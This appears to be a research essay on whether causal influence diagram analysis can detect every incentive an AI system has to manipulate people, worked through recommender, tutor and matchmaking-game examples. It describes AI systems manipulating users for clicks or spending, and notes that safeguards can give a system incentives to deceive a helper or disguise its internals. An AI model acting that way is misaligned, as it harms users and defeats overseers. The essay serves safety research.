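# Can any finite model of human psychology make incentive analysis complete against manipulation?

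## What is incentive analysis, and what would make it complete against manipulation?

Incentive analysis identifies which parts of the world an AI system would score better by influencing. An analyst draws a diagram of the system's choices, the objective its developers train it on, and whatever lies between the two, then uses the diagram's arrows to find where influence would raise the score. People are often in between, because a system that earns its score from clicks, purchases or approval depends on what people believe and feel. Changing those beliefs and feelings can raise the score just as serving them can. A complete analysis would catch every such case, so developers could fix the objective before anyone used the system.

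The diagrams combine influence diagrams with Judea Pearl's causal models. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to lay out a choice so that a person could make it better. In Pearl's models, each arrow is a claim about what would change if someone altered the node at its tail. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) put the two together in *Agent Incentives* to predict how a machine-learning system will behave once it has been trained towards an objective, rather than to help a person choose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) later used the notation in *MONA* to show which incentives a particular training method removes, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses it to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

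### A recommender as a diagram

Everitt and colleagues repeatedly use the example of a system that developers train to collect clicks by choosing which posts to show a user. The developers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests. They do not want it to feed the user polarising material until the user clicks more predictably.

A causal influence diagram of this situation has three kinds of node. A square stands for a decision, which here is the choice of posts to show. A diamond stands for a utility, the quantity the system maximises, which here is clicks. A circle stands for any other feature of the world that matters, and this diagram has three: the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, and the user's later opinions, after the posts have had their effect. Arrows run from the original opinions to the system's model and to the later opinions.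 Arrows also run from the posts to the later opinions and to clicks, and from the later opinions to clicks. The arrow from the system's model to the posts has a different meaning, because an arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it chooses. The arrows in a causal influence diagram never form a loop.

An arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct effect, whatever the numbers turn out to be.

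To get numbers, the analyst gives every node except the decision a function that calculates its value from the nodes pointing into it and a random term for factors outside the model. The system supplies the decision's function, called a policy, which takes the available information and returns a choice. An optimal policy is any policy with the highest expected utility. The same model can represent a long series of posts if the analyst treats the whole policy as one decision.

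### When changing an opinion pays

Take a small version of the recommender. It shows either political or apolitical posts. Political posts leave the user stirred up and apolitical posts leave the user calm. Suppose the expected clicks are these (the numbers are only an illustration):

| | Calm user | Stirred-up user |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical posts | 2 | 5 |
| Political posts | 3 | 6 |

The optimal policy is to show political posts, which stir the user up and bring 6 clicks. We can test whether the user's mood contributes to those clicks by showing the same posts but giving the user the mood that apolitical posts would have produced. Clicks then fall to 3, so the system's effect on the user's mood accounts for 3 of the 6 clicks. The system therefore has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over the mood, meaning that influencing the mood is a means to the system's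 utility.

In symbols, write $D$ for the decision, $X$ for the feature in question and $U$ for utility. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the decision were $d$, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that results when $X$ takes that value and everything else runs as before. Given the information $\mathrm{pa}^D$ that the system has when it chooses, an instrumental control incentive over $X$ exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

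$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

In the example, the left side is 3 and the right side is 6. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which develops these methods, describe the same test in plainer terms. They imagine that the system has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the copy that works through $X$ affects utility.

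Under this definition, an incentive exists whenever the two sides differ, whether by a hundredth of a click or by three clicks, so the test doesn't measure how strong the incentive is. It also doesn't count influence that brings no extra clicks. If the table were changed so that political posts brought 6 clicks and apolitical posts brought 2 regardless of the user's mood, the system would still show political posts and stir the user up, but as a side effect, with no incentive to influence their mood.

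### The path criterion

Analysts seldom have a table like that and may know only roughly what affects what. The arrows alone still answer much of the question. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive over a feature exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision to a utility node through that feature.

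If no such path exists, then either the decision cannot reach $X$, so $X_d$ equals $X$ for every $d$, or $X$ cannot reach utility, so changing $X$ does not change $U$. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal and the incentive is impossible. If a path does exist, let every node along it copy the value of the node before it, and set every other node to zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the best choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under the choice 0, the later nodes on the path copy that 0 and utility is 0. The two sides of the formula differ, so the incentive exists for at least one set of functions that fits the diagram.

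In the recommender's full diagram, only clicks and the user's later opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks. The developers wanted the incentive over clicks, but the incentive over opinions is worrying. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so posts that provoke strong emotion could raise the click rate. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the posts cannot change them, so the criterion rules out an incentive over those opinions.

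The same diagram suggests a possible repair. Suppose the developers reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than for real clicks. No path then leads from the user's later opinions to the system's utility, so the system has no incentive to shift those opinions, but it still has an incentive to pick posts the user would like. Everitt and colleagues add that the model must predict what the original user would click, without the effects of earlier posts, and they suggest training it on how each post would do if the user saw it alone.

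### Complete for the diagram

Everitt and colleagues describe their criterion as sound and complete, in the logical sense. If the criterion is treated as a test for the absence of incentives, soundness means that every absence it finds is real. Completeness means that it finds every absence the graph alone can establish, because wherever a path exists, some choice of functions produces an incentive. Together, these properties mean that the criterion picks out exactly the nodes over which the diagram allows an incentive, so its completeness is relative to the diagram.

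A path in the diagram is a reason to examine a system more closely, but it doesn't prove that an incentive exists. With the altered click table, the diagram still has a path through the user's mood, but the system has no incentive to influence mood, because the arrow from mood to clicks permits an effect that is absent from the table's numbers. This is why Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, hold that a diagram can establish only that an instrumental goal is absent, never that one is present. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, list the resulting false alarms among the method's limitations. They expect false alarms to be uncommon because, in ordinary causal graphs, almost all probability distributions show a dependence where the graph permits one,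 and they think something similar would hold for incentives.

The verdict that matters for safety is therefore that there is no incentive, and it depends entirely on which arrows the analyst left out. *Agent Incentives* gives an example of two diagrams that predict exactly the same joint pattern of decisions, features and utility under every policy. Only one has an arrow from a feature to utility, and only that diagram reveals the incentive. The click tables show how this can happen. Political posts always stir the user up and apolitical posts never do, so anyone watching the system sees 6 clicks or 2 clicks, and both tables fit. The 3 clicks that exposed the incentive belong to a calm user reading political posts, a combination that never occurs. To tell the tables apart, someone would have to change the user's mood by means other than the posts. Logs of user behavior, however extensive,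 will therefore not always be enough to draw the diagram.

The theorem also assumes that the system is perfectly rational. Everitt and colleagues in the 2019 paper call this almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that increasing intelligence approaches. The theorem treats everyone else as fixed, too. Everitt and colleagues of the Working Group warn that the single-decision criterion can mislead when other parties adapt, and users of an AI system do adapt, as when someone who suspects that a feed is manipulating them reads it differently.

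Finally, the framework assumes that every variable takes finitely many values. A political opinion may have two grades or two billion, but not a continuum. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues assume finite sets to avoid the technicalities of probability over infinite ones, and they see little loss because the sets can be arbitrarily large. That seems right for opinions too, since rounding a person's view of a tax to the nearest billionth loses nothing of interest. Deciding which features of the person get a node is much harder, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

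### What counts as manipulation

The mathematics has no term for manipulation, so the same diagram can represent a teacher's influence on a pupil and a swindler's influence on a victim. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing accounts along four axes and does not try to impose one.

In the loose sense Carroll and colleagues use, an incentive for a behaviour exists if that behaviour raises the system's reward in training. Intent is present if the system behaves as though it were planning for the effect on the person, so that the influence is systematic and not a fluke. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to separate manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and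 agrees to it, and from coercion, where the person knows and does not agree. The main difficulty they see with harm is that sorting influence into harmful, neutral and beneficial takes a value judgement. For example, changing the default on an organ-donor form raises registrations by exploiting inertia, and people disagree about whether that harms anyone.

Recent definitions weight these axes differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes covertness, saying that an AI system manipulates when it covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates the process harm of bypassing a person's reasoning, which occurs whether or not the attempt works, from any further outcome harm, such as a changed belief or a bad purchase. The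 European Union's AI Act emphasizes outcomes, since Article 5 bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

A broad definition of manipulation is safer for judging whether an analysis has missed something. Manipulation here means covert influence by an AI system on what a person believes, wants, feels or does that harms the person, where bypassing their judgement counts as harm. The definition does not require incentive or intent, though these explain why a system manipulates and how reliably it will do so again. Carroll and colleagues object to leaving intent out because a system trying things at random during training may do something covert and harmful once and never repeat it, and calling that manipulation seems too lax to them. They may be right about blame, but a guarantee has to protect the person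 affected, and an accident can hurt them just as much.

A causal influence diagram covers only part of this definition. It deals directly with incentives and also bears on intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention formally and proves that it obeys the same path criterion. Roughly, a system intends an outcome if it would be just as content with another action guaranteed to bring that outcome about. The diagram accounts for covertness and harm only through what the analyst chooses to draw and how they judge the result.

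### Why an incentive is neither enough nor required

An incentive is not sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never act on it. Carroll and colleagues note that limited data, too little training or low capacity can keep a system from finding the behaviour that would be rewarded. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines having the incentive separately from acting on it. Under its definitions, a recommender can learn to tamper with its users if it has an instrumental goal over their preferences. It exploits tampering only if its learned policy differs somewhere from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect preferences.

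The other reason is that acting on an incentive can be harmless or even welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that orders maths exercises to improve learning. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it did not. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender with two optimal policies, showing the user what they prefer or showing them addictive content. The user watches under both policies, so the incentive to get the user to watch does not favour the helpful policy over the manipulative one.

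A system can also manipulate people without an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues note that a system with random initial settings could, with a tiny probability, behave in arbitrarily manipulative ways. In their more practical example, language models learn from novels and internet text in which people manipulate each other, and may reproduce that behavior. An analyst who diagrams that training and applies the criterion will find no incentive to influence a future reader's mind, because the score depends on matching the text and no path to utility runs through that mind. The model may still produce a manipulative message when a prompt calls for one. Carroll and colleagues therefore ask analysts to examine the whole training set-up, not only the objective. Farquhar and colleagues concede a similar limit to their own method. It removes the incentive that reinforcement learning supplies,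 but a model that has acquired a "character" from its developers may pursue ends that this training never encouraged.

These failures have different consequences. If a system has an incentive to manipulate but doesn't, developers get a false alarm and perhaps waste some effort, but if it manipulates without an incentive, a system that goes on to harm people passes the analysis. Carroll and colleagues still expect a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives, which is a good reason to do the analysis but not enough reason to rely on it.

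### Complete for the person

To apply incentive analysis to a person, the analyst needs a human model, which is a set of mental features and the links between them that represents the person in the diagram. In the recommender example, the human model consists of the user's opinions before and after the recommendations. A real user also has moods, habits, loyalties and views about whom to trust. An influence route is any causal path by which a system's output can change what a person believes, wants, feels or does. An analysis is complete for a person if it includes every influence route in the real person.

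Completeness for the diagram does not guarantee completeness against manipulation. The theorem holds for whatever diagram the analyst supplies, and a diagram that omits a mental feature cannot flag an incentive to influence it. Everitt and colleagues state in *Agent Incentives* that the causal relationships must be known. They add that this condition is somewhat easier to meet than it sounds, because many of those relationships follow from how the designers built the agent and its objective. That is true of the link between clicks and reward, which is a line of code, but nobody designed the link between a week of angry posts and a person's trust in their neighbours.

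Completeness for the person can mean two things. An analysis is complete in principle if there exists a finite human model that omits no route to manipulation, whether or not anyone could build it. It is complete in practice if people could build such a model, check it and use it. An analysis can be complete in principle but far from complete in practice. For a system that acts in the wider world, Everitt and colleagues suggest in the reward-tampering paper that the state of the environment might be the state of the entire universe as physics describes it. A finite description of that kind, if one exists, omits nothing about anyone's mind, but no one will ever write it down.

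### Two answers and a standard

The optimistic answer is that some finite model of a person is complete for that person. A human being is a bounded physical system, and an AI system reaches it through text, sound and images, so the number of distinguishable effects it can have is enormous but finite. On this view, the path criterion can identify every incentive to manipulate the person once the model is good enough, and every failure so far is due to a lack of effort or data.

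The pessimistic answer is that every finite model of a human leaves out some route to manipulation, and that a capable system will eventually find it. Carroll and colleagues give one reason for this view. A diagram needs an ontology, a set of things that can serve as nodes, and they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate a person's preferences from their beliefs, or either from the AI system that helps shape them. The system may also represent the world in concepts that people lack. Translating between its concepts and theirs could take more computation than anyone has, or be impossible, and in either case people inspecting a plan might not recognize that it ends in influence over a human mind.

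The answers differ only on whether completeness is possible in principle. Someone can accept the optimistic answer and still hold that no usable model will ever be complete. A developer deciding whether to release a system can use only the models that exist.

That developer would like a standalone guarantee that the system will not manipulate the people it deals with, based only on incentive analysis. The guarantee would have to hold even if nobody limited what the system can say or learn about its users, shortened the horizon over which it optimises, or monitored what it does to them. This requires a human model that is complete in practice. It also requires that a system with no incentive to manipulate does not manipulate, and the language model that learns manipulative tricks from novels is already evidence against this.

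## What does the analysis lose when its model of the mind is coarse?

The recommender diagram represented the user's mind with two features, opinions before seeing the posts and opinions after. An analyst could instead use one feature or forty, and the path criterion would still apply. Starting with the coarsest diagram shows how extra detail helps and where it can go wrong.

### One node for the whole person

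The analyst can draw a single node, $H$, for everything a person believes, wants, feels and does from the moment the system acts. An arrow goes into $H$ if something outside the person can affect any part of them, and an arrow comes out if any part of them can affect something outside. The person as they were before the system acted needs a separate node. Otherwise the arrows would form a loop, because the user's opinions would inform the choice of posts and the posts would change the user's opinions. If the system and the person take many turns, the analyst can draw one such node per turn.

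If no directed path runs from the decision to utility through $H$, then no mental feature inside $H$ carries an instrumental control incentive. Suppose some feature did, such as a gambler's belief that their luck is about to turn. By the path criterion, a fully detailed diagram of the gambler would contain a path from the decision to that belief and on to utility. The path begins and ends outside the person, so it must cross in and later cross out. By the rule for drawing $H$, the coarse diagram already contains arrows for both crossings. Shrinking everything between the first entry and the last exit to the single point $H$ therefore leaves a path from the decision through $H$ to utility, which contradicts the assumption that there is none.

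This argument does not depend on which belief it was or on how gamblers think. It holds even for features that no psychologist has named. A single node is therefore enough for the diagram to include every influence route, and the analyst needs to know only what can affect the person and what they can affect in turn.

A system can influence anyone who reads its output, so the analysis can usually rule out an incentive to manipulate people only if nothing they do can affect the system's score. A theorem-proving system meets this condition if a proof-checking program scores each proof on submission and nobody can tamper with the checker. A counterfactual oracle, which is a question-answering system scored only on answers that nobody reads, also meets it. Even then, the result covers only incentives, and a proof could still mislead its readers as a side effect.

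### What detail is for

People provide at least part of the score for many of the systems they talk to. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that human feedback always puts the person on a path from the system's decision to its utility. The person has to observe the behaviour before judging it, and the system can score better by influencing that judgement. This can happen in a single exchange, although the effect is stronger over longer ones.

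The single node therefore flags every system that learns from human responses. A summariser that wins approval with accurate summaries has the same diagram as one that wins it with credible-sounding summaries that leave out the key points.

Adding safeguards does not remove the flag either. Under scalable oversight, a helper system advises the person on what feedback to give, for instance by pointing out an inaccuracy. Interpretability tools show the person some of the system's internal workings. Impact measures penalize the system for changing the person's preferences. Ward and colleagues find that the path through the person's preferences remains in all three cases, and each safeguard can create a new incentive. The system can gain by deceiving the helper, by disguising its internal workings, or, under an impact measure, by keeping the person from developing interests they otherwise would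 have. These safeguards may still make manipulation harder or less rewarding, but the test does not measure this because it only checks whether a path exists.

To tell the two summarisers apart, the analyst has to split $H$ into separate features. Suppose a language tutor is scored on a pupil's test results, and the analyst's diagram has a node for each of three features of the pupil: vocabulary, anxiety about failing, and political views. Lessons affect vocabulary and vocabulary affects results, so the tutor has an incentive to improve the pupil's vocabulary, as intended. Lessons can also raise anxiety, and an anxious pupil may cram, so the tutor may also have an incentive to make the pupil anxious. A reading passage may shift the pupil's political views, but if those don't affect the results, the tutor has no incentive to change them under the criterion. The designers can now keep the path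 through vocabulary and look for a way to remove the one through anxiety. Path-specific objectives, which are designed to make a system disregard its effects through chosen features, need a node for each feature they exclude.

The added detail lets the analyst dismiss some of the alarms that the single node raises, but it reveals no incentive that the single node would have missed. Every dismissal relies on a claim about the mind. Here the claim is that political views do not affect test results, which is false if pupils work harder for a tutor whose politics they share.

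### Missing nodes and missing arrows

An analyst who draws a detailed diagram can leave out a node or leave out an arrow, and the consequences differ.

Suppose the tutor's designers never think of anxiety. They know that lessons affect results in ways other than through vocabulary, so they draw an arrow straight from lessons to results to represent all the other ways, including anxiety. Replacing a path through a node with a single arrow changes no prediction about the remaining features, so the diagram is still true, and the criterion is still right about every node in it. But nobody asks whether the tutor gains by frightening pupils, because the diagram has no node for anxiety.

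Suppose instead that the designers include anxiety in the diagram and draw an arrow from it to test results, but forget that lessons can cause anxiety. No path then runs from the decision through anxiety, so the criterion wrongly rules the incentive out. Because anxiety is in the diagram, it also looks as though someone has checked for that incentive.

A missing arrow is a worse error than a missing node because the diagram shows no sign of it. When a node is missing, a direct arrow still runs from the decision to a human response, and an analyst can ask of any such arrow what steps it leaves out. A diagram with neither the node nor the direct arrow wrongly shows the whole route as safe.

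The repaired recommender from the previous section, which earns its score from predicted clicks, can still have an incentive to influence opinions if its diagram omits an arrow. If the platform retrains the prediction model on clicks from users whom the posts have already changed, later opinions affect the score and the incentive returns. Koen Holtman, who designs safety mechanisms with causal influence diagrams, doubts that platforms can easily avoid this. One user's past clicks seldom reveal that user's original opinions accurately, so a platform has to pool data from many users, and original and influenced opinions are hard to tell apart in the pooled data. Training on a single post per user would keep them separate, but it would discard most of the useful data and perhaps make the recommendations much worse.

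### A matchmaking game

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman give an example in which a repair passes the path criterion but fails because the model is missing a node. A mobile game matches each new player with an opponent, and the matchmaking system is scored on how much the player then spends on weapons. The system can increase that spending by picking a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon, a trick Armstrong and Gorman trace to a patent document. The new player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon, and buys it.

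In the diagram, the choice of opponent affects the player's ranking of the weapons, $R$, and the ranking affects spending. The system therefore has an incentive to change the ranking. The repair is to score the system on what the player would have spent if the ranking had stayed at its original value, $R_0$, with everything else as it was. The new ranking then has no path to utility.

Whether this works depends on what "everything else" contains. A match also gives the player gameplay knowledge, $K$. The original diagram has no node for $K$, so its effect is included in the direct arrow from the choice of opponent to spending.

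Suppose first that the game sells a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better, and that new players know this. The player learns that a sword is useful whichever one the opponent carries. With the ranking back at its original value, the player would buy the cheaper sword after either match. The system therefore gains nothing by showing the player the flashy one, and the repair works.

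Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. It is again no better than the longsword, but it handles differently, so an opponent with a mace teaches the player how to use a mace. Knowledge and ranking now change together. Say that the longsword costs 5 coins and the mace 20 (the prices are only an illustration):

| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge $K$ | Ranking $R$ | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
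| Longsword | Sword | Original | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Mace on top | 20 |
| Mace, with the ranking reset | Mace | Original | Never observed |

The system needs the number missing from the bottom row to score a mace match under the repair. Its data never include that combination, however many players it matches, because the match that teaches a player the mace also raises the mace in that player's ranking.

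Two rules fit everything the system observes. If it uses the rule that spending depends on the ranking, it predicts that a player with the original ranking will spend 5. The mace match then scores no better than the longsword match, so the system gains nothing from the manipulation. If it uses the rule that spending depends on knowledge, it predicts that a player who has learned the mace will spend 20. It then picks the mace-wielding opponent every time, as it did before the repair.

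Suppose a player spends 5 coins, plus $a$ if the player has learned the mace, plus $b$ if the player ranks the mace on top. The observed rows require only that $a + b = 15$. The unobserved player, who has learned the mace but doesn't rank it on top, then spends $5 + a$. Because the system takes whichever match scores higher, it chooses the mace match whenever $a$ is above zero, as reliably at $a = 1$ as at $a = 15$. Every value of $a$ from 0 to 15 fits the data, but only $a = 0$ removes the manipulation.

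Real data would contain a few exceptions. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. That player has mace knowledge and the original ranking, and the system might plan everybody's matches around this one customer. Armstrong and Gorman also expect the system's estimates to be biased towards whatever made money before the repair, since the knowledge that players pick up in those matches is correlated with high spending. The company could settle the matter by teaching some players the mace in a tutorial without an impressive opponent and seeing what they buy, but someone would first have to think of gameplay knowledge as a factor.

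In the mace case, the repaired system behaves as a system aiming at the ranking would. It picks the mace match for 20 coins, which it expects only because earlier players paid that much after the match had changed their ranking. Formally, the change is a side effect, which Everitt and colleagues never meant the criterion to cover, since the system has no incentive over the ranking. But "side effect" understates how much the system's choice depends on that change. Under the knowledge rule, its incentive is over $K$, and an analyst who had drawn $K$ would have found the path.

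### Splitting off more features

In reply to the example, Holtman first objects to dropping the direct arrow from the opponent to spending. Once Armstrong and Gorman add knowledge as a node, their diagram connects the two only through knowledge and ranking, which implies that no other channel exists. Holtman's counterexample is an opponent who is sure to win and then steals everything the player owns, which also raises spending because the player has to buy replacements. The direct arrow should therefore stay, however many nodes the analyst adds.

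Holtman then proposes to extend the repair from ranking to knowledge, scoring the system as though the match had changed neither. The proposal draws on counterfactual planning, a method Holtman (2021) describes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*. The system works out the best action in a planning world, a model that its designers have deliberately made different from reality, and performs that action in the real world. The planning world specifies how the system should reason, so the proposal doesn't require that real players learn nothing from matches.

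With the example prices, resetting both features removes the mace opponent's advantage, because a player with the original knowledge and ranking spends 5 after either match. It also eases the data problem, because every player who has not yet fought a match has both features at their original values, and the company can see what those players buy. Holtman says the construction goes "some way" towards solving the problem of worlds the system never observes. He also prefers to say that cutting a path suppresses an incentive, since others may remain along other paths.

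The analyst can do the same with fear of another defeat, the wish to impress friends, and anything else that can be split out of the direct arrow. Each split leaves the system less able to choose opponents who raise spending, whether fairly or unfairly. If the analyst keeps splitting, the choice of opponent eventually makes no difference to the score. Holtman accepts this and says that a company wanting that result could more easily pick opponents with a random number generator.

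A random opponent may be acceptable in a game, but a recommender that picks posts at random is useless, and the same procedure can produce one. A user clicks on a post only after it catches their attention and makes them expect to enjoy it, and both are changes in the user's mind. If the designers reset these changes too, every post scores the same and the system has no incentive to recommend the ones the user would like. At some point the designers have to stop resetting and leave some mental changes for the system to use.

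Where designers stop adding detail determines how the analysis treats the features they haven't named. When a single node represents the person, the analysis flags influence on unnamed features along with everything else. Once designers split features off one at a time and leave the direct arrow in place, the system is free to use any feature that nobody has thought of. The added detail makes the analysis useful, but an overlooked feature that would have caused a false alarm can now let manipulation go undetected.

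### Does the system know more psychology than its designers?

How much a gap matters depends on whether the system will find it. One argument, which we can call the asymmetry argument, holds that it will. Designers include only a handful of mental features in their model, whereas a capable system that has dealt with millions of people learns a far richer causal model of them. Any route of influence that the designers leave out may therefore be one that the system has learned and they don't know about. Several recent theorems bear on this argument.

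*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which keeps performing well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The changes are interventions that reassign the values of environmental features, and random mixtures of such interventions. The model covers every feature that affects utility, including features the agent never observes. An agent that performs perfectly has the exact model in nearly all environments, and one that performs slightly worse has an approximate model that may omit weak causal links.

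The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches its decision. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, by Ceriscioli and Mohan, gives a numerical example. An agent scores 1 for guessing a hidden feature correctly and 0 otherwise. In a certain situation, the feature is 0 with probability 0.7. If that situation holds with probability $q$, and the feature is otherwise forced to be 1, a guess of 0 is right with probability $0.7q$ and a guess of 1 with probability $1 - 0.7q$. The best guess therefore switches at $q = 5/7$. Anyone who sees where the agent switches can calculate the 0.7, and an agent that switches anywhere else loses points for some values of $q$. A consistently good agent must therefore contain that probability in some form.

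If this carried over to people, a system that performed well no matter how its users' moods and loyalties shifted would have to know how those moods and loyalties affect one another. But the theorem assumes that the decision does not affect utility through the environment, as in classifying a photograph, where the guess does not alter the photograph. By the path criterion, such a task creates no instrumental control incentive over any feature of the environment, and so none over a person. The theorem therefore covers only tasks in which the incentive to manipulate cannot arise. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to other tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

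Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment. The workshop paper with the guessing example gives an algorithm for such a recovery, LearnCID, which must be told in advance how the features directly downstream of the decision respond to it, and reconstructs the rest. For a system that talks to people, those features are whatever a message first changes in its reader, so the algorithm has to be given the step that an analyst of manipulation would most like to learn.

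A different theorem comes closer to the case of manipulation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue goals made up of several steps, in an environment that their actions change. Suppose an agent can handle any goal of up to $n$ steps, and falls short of the best possible success rate by at most a fraction $\delta$. Then anyone who can pose it goals and watch what it does can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

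$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With 101 steps and a shortfall of a tenth, the probability of an effect that occurs half the time can be estimated to within about 0.075. For an effect that occurs once in a hundred times, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about it. Such an agent would have to know the common ways people respond to it but could be ignorant of the rare ones. Agents that pursue only immediate results need not have learned any of these probabilities.

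Richens and colleagues also tested the recovery in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It worked well on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

People fit the theorem's assumptions poorly. The theorem requires the agent to see the full state of its environment, but the agent cannot see into a mind. The theorem also requires that the response to each action stay fixed over time and that every state be reachable from every other. Someone who has fallen for a trick responds to it differently the next time. We could count the memory of the trick as part of the state, but then the agent could not return the person to a state without that memory.

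When two features change at the same moment, an agent can also pursue its goals perfectly well without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues observe that an agent needs this causal knowledge to cope with new environments, but not with new goals. In the matchmaking game, a system could therefore predict exactly what a mace match does to a player without knowing whether learning the mace changes the ranking or the ranking motivates the learning.

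Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the requirement that the agent see the full state and allows agents that act partly at random. The result still requires goals that refer to the real states of the world, such as whether a user is angry. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, such as whether the user clicked, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The theorem therefore does not imply that a recommender scored on clicks has learned anything about its users' minds.

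There is also reason to doubt that competence requires a model at all. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks "with apparently no model in sight". They prove that an observer can nevertheless interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs which it updates. But an agent that can be interpreted this way need not have a richer model of human psychology than its designers have.

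The asymmetry argument is therefore plausible for agents that pursue long, varied goals among people, but unproved for the systems to which analysts most often apply these diagrams. Calling a model "richer" also assumes too much. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a world model as capturing selected properties that suit its purpose. A model suited to selling maces could represent spending in great detail and contain nothing about regret.

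The danger doesn't depend on that argument, however. In the matchmaking game, the system that follows the knowledge rule has a cruder model of the player than its designers do, since it treats the ranking as irrelevant, yet it still manipulates the player. A system that tries things and repeats what works can settle on a way to influence a person without representing it. A node missing from the analyst's model is therefore a risk whether or not the system represents what is missing.

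If capable agents contain good causal models, designers might extract them. Richens and colleagues suggest using an extracted model to check plans for safety, and point out that its accuracy grows with the agent's ability to pursue long-term goals, as do the safety concerns. Extraction could help with missing arrows, since the algorithms estimate how listed features affect one another, but it does much less for missing nodes. LearnCID takes the complete list of features as an input, and the recovery method for general agents uses goals defined over states that somebody has already specified. A designer could use either method to learn how gameplay knowledge affects spending, but only after adding gameplay knowledge to the list.

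## Could a finite model of a human mind be complete in principle?

The single node $H$ omits no influence route, but it doesn't distinguish a lesson from a swindle. Whether a finite model could be complete and also make that distinction depends partly on physics and partly on what kind of thing a belief is.

### A finite number of states

A brain occupies a limited space and contains a limited amount of energy. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived an upper limit on the information that any such system can hold. If a sphere of radius $R$ encloses the system, and $E$ is its total energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass, then the number of bits $I$ in a complete description satisfies

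$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2},$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $c$ is the speed of light. For a brain of 1.5 kilograms inside a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres, the limit is about $2.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. The number of distinguishable states is then at most 2 to the power of that figure. The limit is very generous, though it does rule some things out. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, collected published estimates of how much a human memory can hold, and one of them, $10^{8432}$ bits, is far above it.

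A complete model follows from this. It is a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state the person could be in and every message the system might send. Messages of limited length are also finite in number, so the table is finite. Any influence the system has on the person appears in the table as a shift in these probabilities. Because the table uses probabilities, it doesn't assume that people are perfectly predictable.

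The list of states alone would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, so the table offers completeness only in principle.

### How much detail would be enough?

A usable model would have to be much smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom's report is a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and building software that reproduces its internal causes and effects closely enough to behave as the original would. They distinguish this from simulation, which matches only the outward results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report having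 none.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what a human emulation would need at different levels of detail:

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | Neurons, their connections and their firing | 8,000 | $10^{18}$ |
| Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages | 10,000 | $10^{22}$ |
| Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | $10^{6}$ | $10^{25}$ |
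| Single molecules | Also the position of every molecule | $3 \times 10^{14}$ | $10^{43}$ |

The spiking-neuron model needs about $6 \times 10^{16}$ bits, less than a trillionth of a trillionth of Bekenstein's limit. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most experts expected one of the first three levels to be enough.

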